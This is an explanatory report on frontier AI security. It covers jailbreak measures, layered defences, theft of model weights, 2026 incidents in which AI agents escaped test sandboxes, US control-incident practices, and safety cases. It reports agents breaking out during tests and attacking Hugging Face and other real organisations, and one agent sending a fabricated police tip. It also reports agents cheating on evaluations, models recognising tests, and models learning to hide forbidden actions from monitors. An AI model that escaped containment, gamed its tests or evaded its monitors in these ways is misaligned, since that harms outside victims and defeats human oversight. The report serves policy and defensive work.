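Attackers can also share what they find, which is a bigger difficulty. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and if someone publishes one, *E*(*r*) falls to almost nothing for everybody. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this, risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed months to finish their work. A developer that repaired its safeguards or restricted access within one month would therefore stay below the limit. They call the one-month period arbitrary and the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They also leave open what to do about attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, which probably include some of the most worrying cyberattacks.

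### Measures of strength

The share of harmful requests blocked is the easiest measure to collect. For example, after outsiders reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter blocks other techniques. It also means little unless the developer limits retries. An attacker who gets through 1% of the time will probably succeed within 100 independent attempts, but has only about a 5% chance if the developer bans the account after five.

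Expert hours are a better guide to how much effort an attacker would need. UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the later system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. That is roughly 40 times as long, but two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found much less progress at some companies and outside biology. It also found that more capable models were not noticeably harder to attack.

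By then, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute later needed six hours to develop one for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 may be harder to defeat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that several teams, including the Institute's, had together spent thousands of hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will.

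The hours testers take to break a model's safeguards are hard to compare unless the testers have similar skill, tools and knowledge of the safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, avoids some of this problem by running the same automated attacks on every model and estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures apply only to FAR.AI's tools. A specialist who charged $300 an hour and found a universal jailbreak in seven hours would cost $2,100.

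Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock, which neither hours nor dollars measure. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests that the filter was blocking as a precaution, narrow if it unlocks one harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. This distinction became important three days after Fable 5's release. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make the model identify software flaws, and it placed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

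Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if everyone were held to that standard. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but nobody could check it against an agreed scale of severity because none existed. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the government's response as improvised.

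Anthropic is now drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires and how easily other people could find the technique. This is a good start, but the first and last scores can change even when the jailbreak doesn't. The first falls as rivals release more capable models, because existing tools include other AI models. The last can change overnight if somebody posts the technique online.

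Repair time matters because a universal jailbreak may remove nearly all protection until the developer fixes it. If attackers benefit in proportion to how long the jailbreak works, the 99.5% requirement allows less than two days of complete failure a year, even if safeguards are perfect the rest of the time. Developers would have longer to fix a jailbreak if attacks were slow, as in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues. Detection time is harder to measure, because a developer can't count the jailbreaks it never notices. A standard could have outside testers use a working jailbreak without warning the monitoring staff, and record how long the staff take to notice it.

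### Three layers with one weakness

Because any one safeguard can fail, developers combine several. Suppose a harmful request has to pass three layers, each of which misses 10% of such requests. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of requests. But if one shared weakness, such as a gap in the examples used to train all three, defeats every layer in 5% of cases, all three miss at least 5% of requests.

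| How the layers fail | Each layer alone misses | All three miss together |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.1% |
| With a shared weakness in 5% of cases | 10% | About 5% |

Each layer gets the same test results in both rows, but 50 times as many harmful requests get through all the layers in the second. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would still let about 5% of harmful requests through. A fourth layer that also missed 10% but didn't share the weakness would cut that to about 0.5%, so an identity check may add more protection than another filter.

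Even 5% is too reassuring if readers take it to mean that attackers succeed by luck, because someone who finds the shared weakness can use it every time. A standard therefore has to require testing the complete system, both with a fixed list of requests and against people who study its responses and change their approach. Testing single layers still helps find the cause of a failure, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing both the layers and the complete system.

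The test also has to cover the system people use. A developer may offer the same model through a chatbot, directly to software companies and through a cloud provider, with different safeguards on each. GovAI recommends a separate verdict for each major configuration.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users who run the model on their own computers can switch off the filters, and they have no account for the developer to ban. Basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals, and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls, as UK AISI points out. Any safeguard for such a model has to be built into the weights and keep working however users modify them.

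Refusals and other safeguards trained into a model after it has acquired its knowledge do badly by that standard. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of further training designed to undo them. The researchers instead removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, so their models never learned it. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is a large improvement, but the models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models, and a user could still supply the missing information from elsewhere.

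Results are worse for specialised models trained on DNA or protein sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training could in some cases quickly restore knowledge that developers had filtered out. The UK Institute's study of protein models, listed under 26 October 2026 in *Updates on AISI's work*, found filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable. The results may differ because a model can learn patterns from harmless sequences that also apply to dangerous ones, whereas a missing laboratory instruction is harder to reconstruct from ordinary text.

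A requirement for open-weight models should cover what a model can do after someone modifies it. Testers with a stated budget, dataset and skill level would try to restore the dangerous ability, and the developer could publish the weights only if the modified model stayed below the capability threshold. The budget should be generous, because cheaper methods may appear later and published weights cannot be recalled.

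Open models also limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. In July 2026 the Institute found that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on a new closed model may therefore give defenders only months before similar abilities become available without safeguards. That time still helps if they use it to repair software.

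### Keeping the requirement current

Any fixed strength requirement will weaken as attackers improve. A rule that safeguards must withstand 10 hours of expert effort would have looked demanding in 2025. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a task that took an expert hours may soon take a program much less time. A fixed list of attacks also becomes outdated, and developers can train their safeguards to block the attacks on it.

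FAR.AI partly accepts this objection. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists known kinds of attack that other developers already defend against. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art protection, but that meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and plans to raise the standard over time.

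A standard can also rely less on any one number. It could require independent testers to attack the system regularly with the best current methods, and give the developer a deadline to fix any serious jailbreak or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues go further and want testing to continue throughout deployment. The deadline should depend on how quickly an attacker could cause harm, so a month may be acceptable for a slow biological project but far too long for a cyberattack.

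Deadlines tempt developers to block only the reported technique and leave close variants working. A repair should count as complete only after testers have tried those variants on the version in public use. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the Institute defeated them, but the Institute could not verify the final result because the version supplied for testing had a configuration problem.

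## Securing model weights and containing systems under test

Anyone with a stolen copy of a closed model's weights can use the model like an open-weight one, so filters, account bans and trained refusals no longer constrain them.

A thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. By 2024, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly.

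In the invented biological example from earlier, the unprotected model added 0.02 attacks a year and the limit was 0.0001. Suppose the developer's filters are perfect, but stolen weights would reach the same hostile groups and restore all of the added risk. The chance that a stolen copy is in circulation during the year would then have to stay below 0.5%. At 2%, theft alone would add 0.0004 attacks a year, four times the limit.

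### Levels defined by the attacker

Whether a company is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. It interviewed 32 experts and, with their help, estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each known type of attack. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, gives the number of types as 38.

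| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
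| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same state hackers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

This is a good template for a graded baseline. A rule could require SL3 for a model that crosses one capability threshold and SL4 for a model that crosses a higher one, so every developer would know which attacker it had to withstand. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the same idea to research secrets, which are harder to guard than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation.

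Nobody can directly observe whether a company has reached a given security level. A company that knows of no theft may have excellent defences, may not have attracted a serious attacker, or may have missed the theft. RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Defences that met SL3 in 2024 may also no longer meet it if attackers become more capable, for example if AI lets ten criminals do the work of a hundred.

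### Turning a level into requirements

RAND proposed preliminary benchmarks for each level. The most detailed later attempt, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the highest level, SL5. It is a preliminary draft, published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading developers. It sets out changes to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so that companies already using the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to arrange. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

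Many of the draft's requirements are concrete enough to inspect. The network that handles the model must not connect to outside networks. Computers with direct access to the weights must sit in separate enclaves, each inside a single building, and run only code that has passed testing and has a valid signature. Two people must approve critical operations.

The draft also caps how fast data can physically leave an enclave. Model weights are large, so a low cap makes them slow to steal. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry them out in under half an hour. If the hardware allowed only 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 200 days, giving the developer far longer to notice. An inspector can measure the limit without judging the attacker's skill, and the limit should still work after other defences have failed.

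Other requirements are much harder to verify. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough against a hostile state without government help. They also require developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, but concede that no known method reliably catches sophisticated ones. The draft also has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its buildings, so even full compliance wouldn't provide an independent check.

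No leading developer appears to have published a current security level that an outside assessor has confirmed. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* notes that developers' current levels are not public and can offer only a personal estimate. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND levels for some of its capability thresholds, but these are targets and don't establish how well a model is actually protected. There is also some doubt about how high a level a commercial service can reach. SecurityWeek's 2024 summary of RAND's study reported that current methods were unlikely to secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

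Thiergart and colleagues list a misaligned model as a possible thief, since it might try to copy itself out or sabotage research. They describe this as a form of insider threat that many of the same defences would address, and leave specific measures to a later version of their draft. The question had become urgent within four months of the draft's publication.

### The breaches of 2026

Containment means keeping an AI system from acting outside its permitted environment during training or testing. It matters most when other protections are off. Testers often disable a model's refusals and filters to measure its full capabilities, so the system under test may be both the developer's most capable and its least protected.

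In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026) recounts. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

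Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations. Developers had wrongly told the models that they were in an offline simulation, so the cases are strong evidence that the test arrangements failed but weak evidence that the models would knowingly attack a real organisation. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the damage from the July incidents as apparently limited, though one model tried to access money without permission and another action put malicious code in a public software repository.

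UK AISI also had a breach, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. AISI disclosed the incident and in October published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they trust. It also announced security changes to its test environment and said that more work remained.

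In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Based on his own tally of laboratory reports and documented cases, he thinks the true number is probably over 80. His company sells security services, so he has some interest in a high count, but the delays he lists are long. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system there.

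In March 2026, AISI introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents told to escape can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which a test takes place. The benchmark had already measured some of the ability behind the July incident, but in that incident nobody had told the OpenAI agents to escape. They attacked a real company while working on something else.

The incidents also exposed weaknesses in how the tests were run. A benchmark can't show that a laboratory has misconfigured its own machines, that staff will miss a breach for two months, or that hundreds of agents may join in at once. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating distorts scores, as an earlier section discussed, and it may also harm people outside the test if the agent can reach the internet.

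### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Three breaches in 141,000 runs is about 1 in 47,000. If the runs were independent and alike, the 95% interval would be roughly 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000. At the central rate, a developer that carried out a million such runs a year would expect about 21 breaches.

But in most of the runs, the agent may have had no way to reach the internet, in which case its good behaviour is not evidence of how it would act with access. If only 3,000 of the 141,000 runs took place on machines with a live connection, the rate among runs where a breach was possible would be 1 in 1,000. If all three cases came from the same faulty set-up, they are also closer to one failure than to three.

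The count depends on what qualifies as an incident. Lebanon24's *American Warning*, an Arabic article, relays a figure of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations at an unnamed laboratory. That figure probably comes from the same review and would double the rate. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700. Reviewers can find only what the logs recorded, and a developer that searches its logs carefully will appear to have a worse record than one that never checks them.

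AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and offered the model targets outside the scope of its task. The comparison suggests that Astra is more prone to this behaviour under those conditions, but the 29.2% rate can't be assumed to hold in real tests, since most don't present the same opportunity.

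### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document's title uses "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI, as ExecutiveGov explains.

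The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that serve to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. According to the National Law Review, the rules an agent breaks may be implicit or explicit. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

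A control incident originates with the AI system itself, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. A control incident need not involve hacking. It could be an agent making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine in a way nobody had permitted.

The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an adversary directed. If an agent reads a web page containing a hidden command and obeys it by sending a company's files to a stranger, the agencies treat that action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. The Mitiga co-founder objects that this leaves a blind spot for victims, who lose the same files either way. The article that Lebanon24 relays, sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, also objects that investigators usually don't know at first why an agent acted, only which credentials it used and what it did.

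Separating the causes of unauthorised actions is still useful, because training a model to resist hidden commands may do nothing to stop a model that oversteps by itself. But using the same definition to decide what gets reported causes problems. A shared register could record every unauthorised action by an agent and add the cause once somebody has established it.

### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages. The table's last two columns separate what an outsider with access could verify from what would be left to the company's management.

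| Stage and practice | What an outsider could check | What management decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** 1. Technical controls | Whether agents can reach anything outside an approved list | How much access a task needs |
| **Prepare** 2. Organisational readiness | Whether written risk assessments and records of drills exist | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Detect** 3. Monitoring | Whether monitors cover the model, its harness, the host computer and the network | Where each agent's boundary lies |
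| **Detect** 4. Securing the monitors | How many planted violations the monitors catch, and whether agents can alter the logs | What rate of detection is good enough |
| **Respond** 5. Evidence | Whether the logs are enough to reconstruct what an agent did | How much to preserve |
| **Respond** 6. Shutdown | How quickly staff and software stop an agent in a drill | Which other agents are similar enough to pause |
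| **Recover** 7. Verified containment | Whether the new controls stop a replay of the incident | Whether to accept the leftover risk and restart |
| **Report** 8. Affected parties | How long the company took to notify them | How much of the record to share |
| **Report** 9. Government | Whether the company made the reports that the law requires | Whether to volunteer anything more |
| **Report** 10. The public | Whether and when an account appeared | When publication is appropriate |

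At the preparation stage, the agencies tell operators to design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. This is demanding because the controls should then contain an agent even if there is a mistake in a firewall. The agencies ask for particular care over any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, which would combine a containment failure with a theft. Operators should use both people and AI systems to test the controls before relying on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes a caution that AI should do this testing only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems".

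Operators place "canaries" in their systems, decoys that no legitimate task would touch, so any contact with one is a warning. They should also test their monitors with simulated attacks, because many monitors are AI models, and a watched agent's output could contain something that deceives or disables them. Outsiders have begun to run such tests. AISI's red team has tested the internal monitors of frontier developers, and its July update described early lessons and open problems.

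After an incident, operators preserve the weights, the environment and the logs, including records of blocked actions. They automatically stop the agents concerned, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials the agents obtained. A model from a different family should cross-check the findings, since a closely related model might share the agent's faults. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports warnings at a NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, stopping one computer may not be enough because an agent can work through many connected services.

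The most testable requirement covers recovery after an incident. Before restarting, operators rebuild from versions they have verified, confirm that monitoring and shutdown work, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay has to use the recorded actions, because the model might act differently if it were run again under similar conditions. Passing this check shows only that the route used in that incident is closed.

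The agencies also warn about incidents during training. If a developer penalises a model whenever its monitors notice a forbidden action, the model could learn to avoid being noticed while still taking the action. Operators therefore have to choose a recovery procedure that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. An outsider would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded, since a model that had learned to hide the behaviour would look the same as one that had stopped it.

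In the reporting stage, operators notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target. After meeting any legal duties, operators are asked to send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, and to publish what they can as soon as feasible.

Most of the practices could therefore become a checklist for an inspector, but the most important decision, whether to start or resume a run, could not. Operators may go ahead once senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. An inspector can confirm that the leaders signed, and the agencies recommend independent auditors, but the published accounts don't specify how much risk leaders may accept, how quickly a company must detect a breach or how many planted violations its monitors must catch. A company that took 72 days to notice an incident could still claim to follow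 the practices. Setting a few numerical limits, even crude ones, would improve the standard more than adding an eleventh practice.

### Voluntary practices or an outside body

Four days earlier, AISI had published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which identifies the technical practices that AISI considers most urgent for developers and explains how it will work with industry and others to develop them. Companies could apply the American agencies' list at once, whereas AISI was starting a longer process of working out what good practice is. Both efforts depend on companies' cooperation. AISI also knows from its own breach how a careful tester can fail.

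On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually be public. Their open letter's signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient. They want developers to adopt high-assurance containment immediately, while governments work on formal oversight.

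The scientists would also isolate new systems more strictly than the agencies, which allow an agent to reach approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They want frontier models cut off from all outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Full isolation is simpler to inspect and also protects the weights. It can weaken the evidence, though, because an agent without the internet may perform worse than it would in an attacker's hands. Testers can build realistic copies of outside systems inside the isolated network, but that takes time and the copies will leave things out. For a model whose abilities nobody has yet measured, accepting a less realistic first test seems the better choice.

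Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' call for international oversight. He has argued that the incidents primarily reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. His argument has considerable merit. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for its own incidents, and the scientists themselves called some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

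However, the seriousness of an engineering failure can depend on the model being contained. A misconfigured test machine is a minor fault unless the model running on it can exploit the mistake. OpenAI also said that its agents had used a previously unknown security flaw, which ordinary maintenance could not have fixed in advance. LeCun may be right that these incidents provide little evidence about the risk of human extinction, but developers would still need better containment than they had in July.

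A register could test his view. If poor engineering was the main cause, breaches per run should fall sharply once developers adopt good practice, even as their models improve. If breaches keep occurring in well-built environments, the models' growing abilities would be the more likely explanation. Developers would have to report how many runs they carried out and how they isolated each one, as well as which runs went wrong.

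## Building the argument: safety cases and the burden of proof

A developer that had followed every recommendation so far would have a risk limit, benchmark scores, an uplift trial, red-team results and records of containment drills, but it still wouldn't have shown that its model was safe enough to release. Somebody has to explain how the results fit together, and the explanation may have gaps that no single result reveals. For example, a model might fail every task in a virology test, but that shows little about safety if attackers mainly need help with something else. Even if every score is reassuring, a reader can't tell from the scores alone whether anyone ran the most important test.

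A safety case is supposed to expose those gaps. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that a safety case is an argument about outcomes. The developer has to explain why its evidence justifies the conclusion that this particular system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. It isn't enough to collect relevant information, or to show that it followed good practice and used the best available tests. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

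### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. One part, the objectives, defines what counts as "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, the system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

The arguments are claims that together imply the system meets the objectives. They usually form a tree, in which each broad claim depends on several narrower ones, and the developer states how confident it is in each claim. The evidence supports the narrowest claims and includes test reports, the scripts that produced them, outside red-teamers' findings, and the names and methods of any experts the developer consulted.

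The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. If the system improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

A safety case covers one system, unlike a safety framework, which covers all of a company's models. The case also has to justify the framework by explaining, for instance, why a model just below a capability threshold is safe enough to release. Ziosi and colleagues found this reasoning missing from developers' published policies.

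### What other industries learned

Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to assure safety by following set rules for a product's design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules didn't encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators now commonly must approve a safety case before licensing a facility.

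The evidence for safety cases is weaker than their wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but found little empirical evidence either way. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review.

Critics also worry about bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and they can produce a long, well-organised document without ever trying to prove themselves wrong. Reviewers who see only the finished argument may not learn about tests the writers left out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and "defensible" argument, but nobody knows whether an argument is defensible until someone has attacked it. A standard could require developers to disclose every relevant test they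 ran and to have someone outside the writing team set out the strongest objections.

Specific rules would avoid some of these problems, because regulators can enforce them more consistently and outsiders can scrutinise them more easily. Buhl and colleagues nevertheless think safety cases may suit frontier AI, because experts don't know which precise rules would reduce the risk enough, developers know more than regulators, and only a few well-funded companies would have to write the cases. But if nobody knows which precautions work, reviewers will also struggle to recognise a bad argument.

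### A small case from top to bottom

A developer might claim that its new model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers call this an inability argument, because it depends on what the model can't do even when someone tries to misuse it.

The objective needs a definition of "meaningfully". For example, it could require that a novice using the model be less than twice as likely to succeed as one using the online resources of 2023. The developer would have to use a risk model to show that this threshold keeps the added risk within its limit. The claim covers the current version of the model for the next six months. The developer offers this version through an app and to software companies, but keeps the weights private. The developer tests the model with its safeguards off, so the claim doesn't depend on filters that somebody might get past.

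The claim depends on five narrower ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer knows the realistic routes from a novice to a weapon | A risk model from biologists and security experts, with an outside check | A route that nobody listed |
| 2. The trial's harmless tasks are fair substitutes for the steps on those routes | Experts' comparison of each task with the real step | Signs that a model can help more with the real step than with its substitute |
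| 3. The model less than doubles novices' success at the tasks | A trial whose whole 95% interval lies below a doubling | A wider interval, or a control group that secretly used AI |
| 4. Attackers wouldn't get much more from the model than the participants did | Records of participants' training, results with the best available harness, checks for sandbagging | A better harness, or signs that the model recognised a test |
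| 5. The first four will stay true for six months | Forecasts of better tools, cheap repeat tests, protection of the weights | A new tool that works with the model, further training, or theft |

The claim follows only if all five sub-claims are true. Listing them makes it easier to see where real evidence would fall short. For example, Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to support the third.

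A reviewer can also find mistakes in the logic that no test would reveal. For example, the developer might save money by testing only whether the model helps with the hardest step, because most novices fail there. That test would miss any help the model gives to the few who get past it. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at the hardest step and 40% of those succeed at the next, so that 4% finish. If the model doesn't help with the hardest step but raises success at the next one to 80%, then 8% finish, twice as many as before. The developer would therefore have to test the other steps too, or show that novices can already do them.

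### How confidence falls along the chain

If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims and their doubts are independent, their confidence that all five are true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. With ten sub-claims, it would be about 60%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, they would need to be about 99% confident in each of the five.

Whether the five sub-claims are independent affects the overall figure less than one might expect. The figure would be 95% if a single mistake would make all five false and nothing else could make any of them false, and 75% if no two could be false together.

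The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance that the model is dangerous, because the conclusion may still be true when a sub-claim is false. But a case that sounds convincing can still fall far short of a strict limit. In the invented biological example from earlier, the unprotected model added 0.02 attacks a year and the limit was 0.0001. If this case has a 23% chance of failing, and the model adds that much risk when it fails, the expected addition is about 0.0045 attacks a year, or 45 times the limit. Meeting the limit would require a failure chance below 0.5%, and therefore about 99.9% confidence in each sub-claim. It is hard to see how experts could be that sure they had thought of every route.

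A second argument can help more than further work on the first. Suppose the developer also argues that its safeguards would stop novices, and reviewers are 77% confident in that argument too. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is about 95%. If both depend on the same list of routes, in which reviewers are 95% confident, that chance drops to about 92%.

All these percentages are judgements, so the final number deserves little trust by itself. The calculation is more useful for finding the sub-claim where more evidence would help most.

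### When a model is too capable for an inability argument

An inability argument can fail before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Because a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, a developer that can't show the model lacks a dangerous capability needs another argument, even if nobody has shown that the model has it.

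For more capable systems, Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers argue that effective safeguards are in place, or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Developers can also argue that people or monitoring systems would notice harmful actions and stop them in time.

In the worked case, a safeguards argument would replace the third sub-claim, that the model gives novices little help, with the claim that few novices can get the help it could give. The evidence would come from red-teaming and a calculation like that of Clymer and colleagues. The developer would also need sub-claims about how quickly it bans accounts and fixes jailbreaks, and the argument would depend much more on the security of the weights. Because the argument would rest on more sub-claims, reviewers would need more confidence in each one.

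A safeguards argument can fail overnight if one person posts a jailbreak online, whereas models, tools and users usually take months to improve enough to undermine a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The scope of the safety case should therefore list the events that suspend it immediately.

The argument that a system won't use its capabilities harmfully mainly concerns loss of control, since a person who misuses a model supplies the harmful purpose. Evidence for this argument would have to come largely from tests of how the model tends to behave, which are hard to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested. Buhl and colleagues conceded in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

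### OpenAI's proposal for training

Developers have mostly written safety policies for finished models. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test inside OpenAI, so an argument about public release would have come too late. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company now wrote safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model significantly more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

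OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language article *OpenAI Publishes Safety Guidelines for AI Training* describes the contents in detail.

The documentation would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would use people and AI agents to find training tasks that let a model earn rewards by cheating. They would track whether the model recognises when it is being tested and, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, set thresholds for blocking. Automated graders wouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training against it could teach the model to evade the monitors that read it. Developers would attack their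 own test environments to find weaknesses and keep records that nobody can alter. If staff didn't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Before a run could go ahead, someone else on the team would write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The team responsible for the run would have to respond to the report. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the case. If anyone later found a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the developer would pause all affected runs.

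The dissent report is the best part of the proposal because it directly addresses the worry that writers look only for supporting evidence. But the dissenter would still be a colleague of the people whose work the report might delay, and everyone with a veto would work for the company.

The proposal is less convincing as a description of a safety case. Accounts of it list many safeguards and procedures but omit the objective they should meet, a maximum level of risk. A developer could complete every item without explaining why the items together were enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the proposal a good list to aim for but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

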